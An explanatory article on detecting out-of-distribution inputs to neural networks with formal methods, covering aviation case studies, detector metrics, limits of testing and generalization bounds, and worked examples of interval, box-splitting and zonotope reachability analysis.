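# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with formal methods: reachability analysis around a neural network's training data

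## Unfamiliar inputs and what a formal proof about a network says

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained neural network comes from the same source as its training data. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving what a computer program can and cannot do. Several research and industrial groups, many of them in aviation, combine the two. They compute everything a network could output for a region of familiar inputs, which is called reachability analysis, and treat inputs outside such regions as untrusted.

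TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing system from Boeing, shows why detecting unfamiliar inputs is worth the effort. A camera on the right wing films the runway ahead. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading angle, which a hand-written controller uses to steer. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) simulated over 4,000 runs at random daylight hours, in random weather, starting up to 8 metres off the centreline. The aircraft got within 1.5 metres in the first ten seconds and stayed there in only 55.2% of the runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%.

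One cause was the aircraft's own shadow. Soon after noon, under a clear sky, the shadow enters the picture and moves across it, and tracking became erratic. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon tracking problems disappeared. They also replayed the failures they had found with the true position in place of the network's estimate, and the aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's estimates caused the failures. The training pictures may have lacked shadows. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, since *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes TaxiNet's training set as finite, while light, weather and camera imperfections vary widely in operation.

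An ordinary network has no mechanism for withholding an output, so it gives a position for every picture, with or without a shadow. Designers can train it to estimate its own uncertainty too, but *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) warns that such estimates will be inaccurate in abnormal conditions, when a pilot would need them.

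### The network

The proofs are easiest to follow for a feed-forward network with ReLU units. Numbers enter at one end, pass through layers of neurons and leave at the other. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the layer before by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. That last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For a whole layer,

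hᵢ = max(0, Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where h₀ is the input, hᵢ lists the outputs of layer i (its activations), and the weights Wᵢ and constants bᵢ come from training and stay fixed afterwards. The output layer usually leaves out the max.

For a sense of scale, one Airbus network estimates 81 stresses in an aircraft's structure from 216 loads, using two hidden layers of 165 neurons. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) tried to prove properties of this network in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, and their results come up again below.

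### Three ways to be unfamiliar

Researchers usually assume that training data are sampled from a probability distribution, which describes how often each kind of input occurs and is normally unknown. An in-distribution input comes from that distribution. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one, for example because it shows a new kind of object or because a sensor is failing. People in industry often define OOD inputs more loosely, as inputs that differ significantly from the training data. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (2023) argues that this definition is ambiguous, and that the ambiguity casts doubt on the measures researchers use to evaluate detectors.

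Engineers also write down the conditions in which a system has to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for take-off, with airspeed from zero to Mach 0.4 and altitude from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it.

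A heavy cargo aircraft that reaches Mach 0.45 on take-off is outside the network's operational design domain (ODD), and a one-line rule on airspeed can detect it. A departure from an airfield at 14,000 feet is inside the ODD but improbable under the training distribution if most of the recorded flights left from near sea level. It may still have been drawn from that distribution.

An input can also lie inside the ODD and be of a common kind, yet have no training example near it. This rarely happens with two input variables, but it is hard to avoid with the 216 loads on the Airbus network. Splitting each load's range into a low half and a high half already gives 2²¹⁶ combinations, about 10⁶⁵. Loads on a real aircraft move together, so far fewer combinations occur in flight, but representative data can still leave wide gaps between the points.

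In practice, the training distribution and the ODD overlap only partly. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked a public collection of 12,212 synthetic runway pictures for training landing systems against an ODD for the task. Only 7,868 of the pictures, about 64%, were inside it. For a network trained on the full set, the rest would be in-distribution but outside the ODD.

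An OOD input can also lie among the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions software that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. A reading of 30 on a freezing day then looks like a warm temperature, and a detector given only that number cannot catch the error. A long run of such readings might reveal the fault. This is one reason to check separately whether a single input is far from the training data and whether the inputs as a whole have drifted from the training distribution, as *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019) does.

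### Scores, thresholds and two numbers

A detector is any procedure that labels an input in-distribution or OOD. Most detectors compute a score that is higher for stranger inputs and flag any input that scores above a threshold. A monitor is a detector that runs alongside a deployed network and warns when an input, or the activations it produces, falls outside a stored region. A false alarm is a warning on an acceptable input, and a miss is a failure to warn when a warning was needed.

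*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) names the two standard measures of a detector, AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) and FPR95. In a made-up example to show how to read them, nineteen in-distribution inputs have the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 19, and a twentieth has a score of 30. Five OOD inputs score 12.5, 25, 26, 35 and 40.

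Pairing each of the five OOD inputs with each of the twenty in-distribution inputs gives 100 pairs. The OOD input has the higher score in 90 of them, so the AUC is 90%. Random scores would give an AUC of 50% on average. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, and lower is better. Here, a threshold of 19 passes nineteen in-distribution inputs and one OOD input, which scores 12.5, so FPR95 is 20%.

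Neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate depends on how rare OOD inputs are in service, but that rarity matters a great deal to an operator. If the same detector receives 10,000 inputs, ten of them OOD, it flags eight of the ten along with about 500 ordinary inputs, so fewer than one warning in sixty is correct. Hodge and colleagues recommend that a safety requirement at least specify a false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

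Whether an input is unfamiliar is also a separate question from whether the network gets it wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) uses the term "out of model scope" for the inputs that a particular network gets wrong, a set that will probably change with the weights. Dario and colleagues tested how well monitors for unfamiliar inputs predict errors. They ran a runway-detection network on 2,212 test pictures with an ODD monitor that checked the aircraft's position and attitude, and an OOD monitor that flagged pictures with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges. The network erred on about 20% of the pictures. They report that the ODD monitor rejected 23% of the pictures with errors and 20% of those without, while the OOD monitor rejected 20% and 19%. Both were therefore close to useless for predicting errors on ordinary pictures. A third monitor,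 which checked the network's internal values, did better, rejecting 20% of the pictures with errors and 8% of those without.

The OOD monitor reacted to some kinds of damage. It rejected every picture that the researchers blurred with medium or heavy defocus, although the network still classified most of the medium-defocus pictures correctly. With medium frosted-glass blur, it rejected only about 19% of pictures, roughly the same share as when they were undamaged.

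### What a proof adds to a test

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes formal methods as techniques that use logic and mathematics to give rigorous guarantees about software. Aircraft makers already rely on them for conventional code. One tool, Astrée, checks C programs of a few million lines for run-time errors such as invalid memory accesses, with very few false alarms.

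How can a finite calculation cover infinitely many inputs? Take a toy network with one input x between 0 and 1 and three ReLU neurons:

f(x) = 100·max(0, x − 0.50) − 200·max(0, x − 0.51) + 100·max(0, x − 0.52)

Suppose we want to check whether a network's output stays below 0.5 for every input between 0 and 1. The output is zero except for a spike between inputs 0.50 and 0.52, where it rises to 1 and falls back to zero. Eleven tests, at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, all give zero. A hundred random tests would miss the part of the spike that reaches 0.5 or higher more than a third of the time.

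A proof uses the shape of the function. The graph is a straight line between the points where some ReLU switches on or off, and each straight piece is highest at one of its ends. Checking the output at 0, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 1 is therefore enough to cover every x in the range. Here, x = 0.51 is a counterexample. If the output were below 0.5 at all five points, that would prove it is below 0.5 across the whole range.

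Real networks have too many switches for this. The 330 hidden neurons of the Airbus network allow up to 2³³⁰ on-off combinations, around 10⁹⁹, so practical verifiers use bounds that are less exact but need less computation.

A verifier is *sound* if everything it proves is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it either proves or finds a counterexample to every property it is given. A sound but incomplete verifier can return no answer about a property that holds.

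Ducoffe and colleagues used both kinds on the Airbus network. They tested whether its estimates are stable, meaning that if every load shifts by at most 5%, each of the 81 stresses stays within 5% of its original value, or within a fixed margin when the stress is small. Airbus had previously checked this by random sampling around a point, which covers only some of the possible shifts and, with 216 loads to vary, takes a lot of computation. The team took 1,000 test points that matched the training distribution. For a version of the network trained for 500 passes through its data, a quick search found counterexamples near 448 points. A fast incomplete verifier then proved stability near 529 of the others, and a slow complete one proved it near the last 23. Running all three steps took 320 seconds, compared with 1,091 for the complete verifier alone.

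Those were early prototypes and the tolerance is strict, but 448 failures in 1,000 on in-distribution points is a lot. Each of the 552 proofs covers a small box around one point, so a load pattern outside all the boxes has no guarantee. A network can also be stable throughout a box and still be wrong there. Urban and Miné point out that soundness for neural-network verifiers typically holds for exact real numbers, while the onboard computer rounds its calculations.

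### Where to draw the region

Every formal proof about a network needs a region of inputs. Methods that use proofs or stored regions to judge unfamiliar inputs differ mainly in where they place that region.

One option is to take a neighbourhood of each training example, meaning all inputs within a stated distance of it. Before the system enters service, engineers compute a set guaranteed to contain every response the network can give to inputs in that neighbourhood. In service, an input triggers a warning if the network's response to it falls outside all the stored sets. The Airbus boxes were calculated the same way, but around held-out test points, because their purpose was to audit the network. Small neighbourhoods leave most of the input space uncovered, and large ones make the computed sets loose.

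A box can also be drawn around recorded activations. Yahiaoui and colleagues build on a method that runs the training data through the network, groups similar examples, and stores the lowest and highest value of each monitored neuron in each group. If a neuron stayed between 0.2 and 3.1 for a whole group, a new input that drives it to 5 is outside that group's box. The method takes little compute and works on large image networks. In its plain form, though, it involves no proof, because the box only summarises a finite list of observations. An unfamiliar input still lands inside the box if its activations fall within the recorded ranges.

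When a network has only a few inputs, a verifier can divide up the input space itself instead of working from data points. In a presentation published by MathWorks, Collins Aerospace divides a bounded space into cells, refines them step by step, and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a limit everywhere in each cell. The take-off domain has 100 cells when speed and altitude are each divided into ten slices. Dividing each of 216 loads into ten slices would produce 10²¹⁶ cells.

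The last option is to wait for the new input and draw the region around it. A verifier then tries to prove that the network predicts the same class throughout that region. Such a proof is called a robustness certificate. This approach needs no stored data, but the verifier has to finish the proof while the system is running. Another drawback is that inputs unlike the training data can also be certified. *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (2024) shows in theory that verifiers certify inputs sufficiently far from the training distribution as robust. A certificate is evidence that no decision boundary is nearby, and far from all the data there may be no boundary for a long way in any direction.

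## Why representative data does not fix behaviour between the data points

A data set is representative when each kind of input appears in it about as often as engineers expect in use. A network that does well on a representative test set will usually do well in service, but it could still do almost anything on rare inputs and in the gaps between examples. This is a reason to compute its behaviour in those gaps as well as test it.

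### What a clean test record guarantees

Suppose a network passes 10,000 tests on inputs drawn at random from the conditions of use. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of passing every test would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. We can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%.

That figure is an average over all the inputs the network receives. A situation that arises once in 100,000 inputs has a (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, chance of being absent from all 10,000 tests. If the network always fails in that situation, its overall failure rate rises by 0.001 percentage points, and the bound of 0.03% can still hold. A network that processes 30 camera images a second would then fail this way about once an hour on average.

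More testing helps, but slowly. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the aviation target for a function such as flight control as at most one failure in a billion operating hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone takes three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying around the clock would need more than 340 years to accumulate those hours.

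The calculation also assumes a random sample, and Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that random sampling is rarely possible with images. It can work in a narrow setting. For example, if X-rays change little from year to year, all the X-rays from one hospital in one year are a fair sample for that hospital, though not necessarily for nearby hospitals. For most image collections, someone instead picks a list of categories and fills each one with images from search engines or a camera.

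Small biases in how test images are selected can make measured accuracy much less precise. Suppose a test set contains half of all possible images, and the correlation between an image being in the set and the network classifying it correctly is 0.1. By Goldman and Tsotsos's formula, the measured accuracy is then no more precise than one from 100 randomly chosen images. The 0.1 is illustrative, and nobody can estimate the real correlation from the test set itself. But Goldman and Tsotsos also cite classifiers that did much worse on new test sets that researchers had assembled in the same way as the originals.

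### Empty cells

Dividing the range of each of ten inputs into tenths gives 10¹⁰ cells, or ten billion. A million data points reach at most a million of them, which is 0.01%. Even a cell that contains a data point has been checked only at that point. The numbers are far larger for images. Goldman and Tsotsos quote 10⁴⁰⁰ as a very conservative lower bound on the number of different 1,200-by-1,200 pictures that a camera could take.

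When a network has only three or four inputs, engineers can fill every cell of the input space with data. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this at the German Aerospace Center with two prototype collision-avoidance systems. Each system has a table that gives the correct advice at every point on a grid, and small networks learn to reproduce the table in less memory. The networks for horizontal manoeuvres had 53,792 grid points each, and those for vertical manoeuvres had 4,053,465. The researchers trained and tested each network on all of its grid points.

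The best-balanced designs reproduced at least 97% of the table. An error rate of up to 3% on a network's own training data is far too high for collision avoidance, so the researchers store the correct answer for every point the network gets wrong. The combination is right at every grid point, but they have no such guarantee between grid points. The bearing of the other aircraft, for example, takes 41 values over a full circle, about nine degrees apart. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier version of the method that covered a slice of the same problem with 304,000 boxes and used a verifier to check the network's advice throughout each box, including between grid points.

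### Many functions fit the same data

Empty cells would be harmless if the surrounding data determined what the network does inside them. They don't, as a wider version of the earlier three-neuron spike shows:

g(x) = 100·[max(0, x − 0.4) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.6)]

The function g is zero at x = 0 and at x = 1, where the bracket is 0.6 − 1.0 + 0.4, but at x = 0.5 it is 100 × 0.1 = 10. Adding g to any network with one input changes the network's output only between 0.4 and 0.6. If no training example lies in that interval, the training error stays the same, and so does the error on any test set with the same gap.

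The same construction works with more inputs. For each of ten inputs, three neurons can build a smaller tent that rises to 1 in the middle of one chosen tenth of the range and is zero outside it. One more neuron computes max(0, t₁ + t₂ + … + t₁₀ − 9), where t₁ to t₁₀ are the heights of the tents. The sum can exceed 9 only if all ten tents are above zero. So 31 neurons can place a spike of any size inside just one of ten billion cells.

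Large networks are flexible enough to fit their training data and still behave erratically between the data points. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) notes that they can fit even random labels, which have no pattern to learn. A low average error does not rule out spikes in the learned function either. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) proved that certain "spiky-smooth" methods can fit noisy data exactly and still have an excellent average error, because the spikes are so narrow. These spikes sit on the noisy training points, and infinitely wide networks with ordinary ReLU units do not share this property. The result shows a limit of average error as a measure and does not describe a typical trained network.

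### Abrupt changes near the data

A trained network's output can change abruptly near familiar inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to change the network's answer. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) mentions a classifier that no longer recognised a stop sign with graffiti on it, and another that called a benign skin lesion malignant after researchers added noise to the picture.

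One explanation is that networks rely on patterns that are predictive but fragile. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes the main experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues (2019) altered images slightly so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each image with the network's wrong answer. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained on these images still did well on unaltered ones, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. Some adversarial examples don't use such patterns, and the 2026 paper treats these separately as "adversarial bugs".

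If the explanation is right, more representative data will not remove the problem, because the fragile patterns are useful on that distribution. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) finds them throughout medical images too. Training on adversarial examples can make a network less sensitive, but *Ignition Phase* (2025) describes a drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs as a common result. Current language models have a related weakness. Levy and Perl cite tests in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5–20% of cases after minor changes to the prompt's form.

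Adversarial examples usually come from a deliberate search. When nobody is attacking the system, a random disturbance of the same size is much less likely to cause an error. Levy and Perl therefore favour estimating how often random disturbances around an input change the answer. On collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, their preferred method came within 1% of the exact frequency in under 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. That is accurate enough to tell a mostly safe neighbourhood from a bad one, but far too coarse for a target of one failure in a billion hours. The quick search on the Airbus network also showed that abrupt changes are not always hard to find.

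*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) sorts unintended behaviour by where the input lies. *Generalization* is the response to new inputs that are inside the ODD but between the training points. *Stability* is the response to small disturbances around a training point, and adversarial examples are failures of stability. *Robustness* is the response near the edge of the ODD. Other researchers often use "robustness" for stability too, and a "robustness certificate" is a proof of stability in Cofer's sense.

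The same network can behave safely in one situation and unsafely in another. Cofer and two colleagues used a verifier called Marabou to prove that a Boeing collision-avoidance network always turns the aircraft away from another that is flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But they found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. That case is at the edge of a range, which engineers would routinely test in conventional aircraft software.

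### The case that training favours smooth functions

The spike made of 31 neurons is contrived, and nothing in ordinary training would push a network towards it. Wilson (2025) argues more generally, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, that a flexible model can generalize well if it has a soft preference for simple solutions, so that it uses its full flexibility only when the data require it. Wilson's example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, countless wiggly curves fit them perfectly, but the line has the lowest penalty. In a comparison on three problems, a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and a 15th-degree polynomial without the penalty, at every size of data set.

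This explains well why networks mostly behave sensibly between examples, and it makes the existence of bad functions much less worrying, but it depends on the simple function being the right one. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a study of an idealised theory of learning, concludes that every learning method, including deep networks, needs restrictive assumptions. Sometimes the real system changes abruptly, as when the lift on a wing grows steadily as the nose rises and then drops when the wing stalls. If the training flights never came close to a stall, the simplest function that fits the data predicts that lift keeps growing.

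A simple function can also be unstable. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The data form clusters in d-dimensional space, each with one of two labels. The cluster centres lie at distance √d from the origin, in nearly perpendicular directions. The distance between clusters is therefore of the order of √d, and there exists a network that changes its answer only when the input is disturbed by about that much.

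Training finds a different network. Frei and colleagues study gradient flow, an idealised form of the usual training procedure with infinitely small steps. Once the training error is low enough, the weights approach, up to an overall scale, a solution of this problem (strictly, a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for one):

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

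Here θ is the list of all weights, N(xᵢ) is the network's output for example i, and yᵢ is that example's label, +1 or −1. So training tends towards small weights, a kind of simplicity, and Frei and colleagues prove that the resulting network classifies new data well even when it has far more weights than examples. But small weights do not keep the decision boundary far from the data. A disturbance much smaller than √d changes the network's classification, and the same disturbance works on different inputs and on different networks trained this way. An earlier paper, *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), showed something similar for disturbances of the training examples.

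This instability can be avoided. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version and proved that training on the same kind of data then produces a network that generalizes well and resists small disturbances. Both theorems concern shallow networks trained on cleanly clustered data. They show that a preference for simplicity can make a network either robust or fragile, depending on the architecture and the data, so engineers have to check the trained network itself.

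### The case that real data fill little of the space

Real inputs are correlated, like the loads on the Airbus network, so most of the ten billion cells never contain an input in practice, which seriously weakens the coverage figure. If ten inputs vary in only five independent ways, there are only 100,000 cells to fill, and a million points would average ten per cell. Cofer lists testing on this lower-dimensional set of realistic inputs, called a manifold, among the tools for trustworthy networks.

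Representative data are not spread evenly, however. If a cell receives one in ten million inputs, a million-point sample will contain no points from it about 90% of the time, regardless of the number of dimensions. Engineers should add rare cases on purpose, but the data set is then no longer representative, and they can only add the cases they know about.

Inputs can also leave the manifold, where the training data do not constrain the network's output. For example, suppose an aircraft has two airspeed sensors, with readings x₁ and x₂, that agreed in all the training data. The formula x₁ + c·(x₁ − x₂) then gives the correct airspeed on the entire data set for any value of c. If the second sensor ices up and reads zero while the first correctly reads 100 knots, the formula gives 200 knots with c = 1 and zero with c = −1.

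Ordinary training does not determine c. In a linear network with these two inputs, every training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. A penalty on large weights would push the network towards the plain average of the two sensors, which is 50 knots here and also wrong. For networks with a hidden layer, *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 paper on how adversarial examples arise when the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Networks are often highly confident on such inputs, so their confidence gives little warning.

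Someone also has to specify where the manifold is. Wing writes the task of verifying a learned model as D, M ⊨ P, meaning that under assumptions D about the data, model M has property P. Conventional proofs cover all inputs of a program, but a learned model is only meant to work on inputs that occur in the real world, so D has to describe data that nobody has seen yet. Wing points out that this is close to circular, since the assumptions may well be the same ones used to build the model. One of her suggestions is to start from a description small enough for people to check by hand. People can check a range of speeds and altitudes this way, but not a description of every realistic runway picture, which researchers normally have to learn from the same finite data.

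### The case that error bounds now work for large networks

Learning theory has its own guarantees, called PAC bounds, for "probably approximately correct". They limit a network's average error on new data and hold with high probability over the random choice of training data. Wilson gives a simple one:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ·√[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

R(h) is the average error of network h on new inputs, and R̂(h) is its average error on n independent training examples. The error on a single input varies over a range of Δ, which is 1 if we count mistakes. The chance that the bound fails is δ. P(h) is the weight we give each possible network before seeing the data, with more weight for simpler ones. If the trained network compresses to a file of B bits, then log 1/P(h) is roughly 0.69·B. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one network to a probability distribution over networks.

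If a network compresses to 100,000 bits and δ = 1%, the square-root term is 1.86 with 10,000 training examples. The bound then allows an error rate of 186%, so it is worthless. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) calls such bounds vacuous and says that bounds for deep networks used to be vacuous. With a million examples, the term is 0.186 and the bound is informative.

The bounds have become much tighter. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first informative ones for ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 classes, but described them as "far from tight". *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) now certifies error rates of at most 23.1% on ImageNet, 12.1% on the 100-class CIFAR-100 and 1.4% on the ten-class CIFAR-10. These figures are for a classifier that compares an image with its nearest neighbours, using features from a large pretrained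 network. Some bounds are still loose. For networks that classify handwritten digits, *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) gives bounds of 8.8–9.4%, about ten times the measured test error of 0.8–1.0%.

Language models with up to billions of parameters have informative bounds too. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), measured in nats, a unit of information. In a typical case the training error is around 2 nats, and the bound adds at most about 1.8. Random guessing would give an error of about 11 nats.

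These guarantees are no longer empty for modern networks, but they guarantee only a low average error. A network with a bound of 1.4% could still fail on every input of a kind that makes up 1% of use, and the one-in-100,000 situation is a thousand times rarer than that. Finzi and colleagues also note that their bounds concern single-token predictions on natural text, and that the quality of what a model writes may matter more. A tight bound may also not explain why a network generalizes. *Position* (2025), a critical audit of such measures, found that the complexity term in one leading bound hardly changed with the amount of training data.

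PAC bounds also assume that the data in use come from the same distribution as the training data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) proposes the more demanding goal of keeping the risk below a tolerance for a range of distributions over possible scenarios. That would protect against rare situations becoming common, as long as someone has listed those situations. It would not help with the cases in *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems*, where the system itself begins to behave differently while its data still look normal. An OOD detector that examines only the inputs would also miss these cases.

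A proof over a region covers every input in it, however rare, so it does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. In Collins Aerospace's cell-by-cell method, engineers also sample or generate new data wherever a proof fails (Clavière, 2025, *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*). This adds data where the network's behaviour is still in doubt, even if those inputs rarely occur in flight.

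## Computing everything a network can output around a training point

Reachability analysis starts with a set of inputs and computes, layer by layer, a set that contains every output those inputs can produce. Around a training point, the starting set is usually a box in which each input value can vary by up to a fixed amount. Computing the exact set of outputs, called the reachable set, often takes too much computation, so most tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set guaranteed to contain it. If every output in the over-approximation meets a requirement, the network meets it for every input in the starting set. Otherwise, the network may still meet the requirement, and a tighter set or a counterexample is needed to find out.

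A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

At the training point (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 0 and y is 0.2. If each input can move by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose y must not fall below −0.05 anywhere in this box.

### Interval propagation

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron separately. The difference x₁ − x₂ ranges from 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. Since max(0, z) never decreases as z increases, applying it to both ends of each range gives h₁ in [0, 0.4] and h₂ in [0, 0.2]. The lower bound on y combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and the upper bound combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, so y lies in [−0.2, 0.4], a range too loose to prove the requirement.

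The true range is [0, 0.4]. In this box x₁ is never smaller than x₂, so h₁ is x₁ − x₂. Where x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, h₂ is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0. Elsewhere, y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 − 2x₂, which is at least 0 because x₂ is at most 0.5.

The interval bound is too low because it combines two neuron outputs that cannot occur together. The first neuron outputs 0 only when x₁ = 0.5, and the second outputs 0.2 only when x₁ = 0.7. Interval arithmetic keeps only the two ends of each neuron's range, so it loses the fact that both neurons depend on the same x₁. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives an extreme case in which x lies in [−1, 1] and interval arithmetic computes the range of x − x as [−2, 2], although x − x is always 0.

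The French research institute CEA-List has developed the verifier PyRAT since 2019, and its users include Airbus and Renault, according to CEA-List's *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition*. By default, PyRAT computes intervals alongside its more precise methods because intervals need only about two operations for each one in the network.

### Splitting the box

Smaller boxes give tighter bounds. Halving the range of both inputs makes four boxes, and interval arithmetic gives these results:

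| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 |

Every input is in one of the four boxes, so y is at least −0.1 throughout. The bound is twice as good as before but still not enough.

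It matters which input we split. The output y is low when h₁ is low and h₂ is high. A large x₂ has both effects, but h₁ is low when x₁ is small and h₂ is high when x₁ is large, and this conflict causes all of the error. Splitting x₁ alone in half also gives a bound of −0.1, with two boxes instead of four. Splitting it into quarters gives −0.05, which proves the requirement with four boxes. Splitting both inputs into quarters gives the same bound but takes 16.

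PyRAT automates this with a form of *branch and bound*, keeping a list of unsolved boxes. It takes a box off the list and computes bounds for it. If the bounds prove the requirement, that box is finished, and if they prove a violation, the whole search stops. Otherwise PyRAT picks an input, splits the box along it and puts the pieces back on the list. This works well with few inputs, but not with the 216 loads of the Airbus network, where halving every range once gives far too many boxes.

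### Keeping track of shared inputs

A zonotope is a set in which every quantity is a formula in shared variables, each ranging over [−1, 1]. In the example, x₁ = 0.6 + 0.1ε₁ and x₂ = 0.4 + 0.1ε₂. Sums and differences of such formulas are exact. The first neuron's input is never negative here, so

h₁ = 0.2 + 0.1ε₁ − 0.1ε₂

The second neuron's input, z₂ = 0.1ε₁ + 0.1ε₂, can be negative or positive, so verifiers call the neuron *unstable*. No single formula of this kind describes a ReLU that switches on partway. For an input between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, Lemesle and colleagues use a sloping band that contains the ReLU's graph:

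h = az + b/2 + (b/2)ε₃, with a = u/(u − l) and b = −ul/(u − l)

The new variable ε₃ covers the height of the band. With l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, a is 0.5 and b is 0.1, so h₂ = 0.05 + 0.05ε₁ + 0.05ε₂ + 0.05ε₃. Subtracting this from h₁ gives

y = 0.15 + 0.05ε₁ − 0.15ε₂ − 0.05ε₃

The absolute values of the three coefficients add up to 0.25, so y lies in [−0.1, 0.4]. Zonotopes achieve in one pass what intervals needed a split to achieve, because the two ε₁ terms partly cancel. Splitting the range of x₁ in half and using zonotopes on each half raises the lower bound to about −0.07.

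The cancellation is especially useful for classifiers, which compare scores to choose a class. In an example from Lemesle and colleagues, one score is 3ε₀ + 2ε₁ − 2 and the other is ε₀ + 2ε₁. Their ranges are [−7, 3] and [−3, 3], so from these ranges alone, either score could be higher. But their difference is 2ε₀ − 2, which is never positive, so the first score never exceeds the second.

Zonotope analysis becomes slower as networks grow, since each unstable neuron adds a variable. PyRAT can merge variables to limit the slowdown, which keeps the result sound but makes the bounds looser.

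The band also allows impossible values. The formula for h₂ can go down to −0.1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. *Star sets*, used by the tools NNV and nnenum, add linear constraints such as h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ z₂ to rule such values out. Finding the lowest or highest value then requires linear programming, the standard method for optimising a linear formula under linear constraints. PyRAT has a similar kind of set, the constrained zonotope, and a cheaper way to bound it. For a quantity β + Σαⱼεⱼ with one constraint b + ΣAⱼεⱼ ≥ 0,

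lowest value ≥ β − λb − Σ|αⱼ − λAⱼ| for any λ ≥ 0

For h₂ with the constraint h₂ ≥ 0, the lower bound is −0.1 at λ = 0, −0.05 at λ = 0.5 and 0 at λ = 1. All three bounds are valid, and the last is the tightest. PyRAT can therefore improve λ step by step and stop at any time with a valid result.

These constraints do not improve the lower bound on y. At the corner (0.5, 0.5), z₂ and the real h₂ are both 0, but the top of the band allows h₂ to be 0.1.

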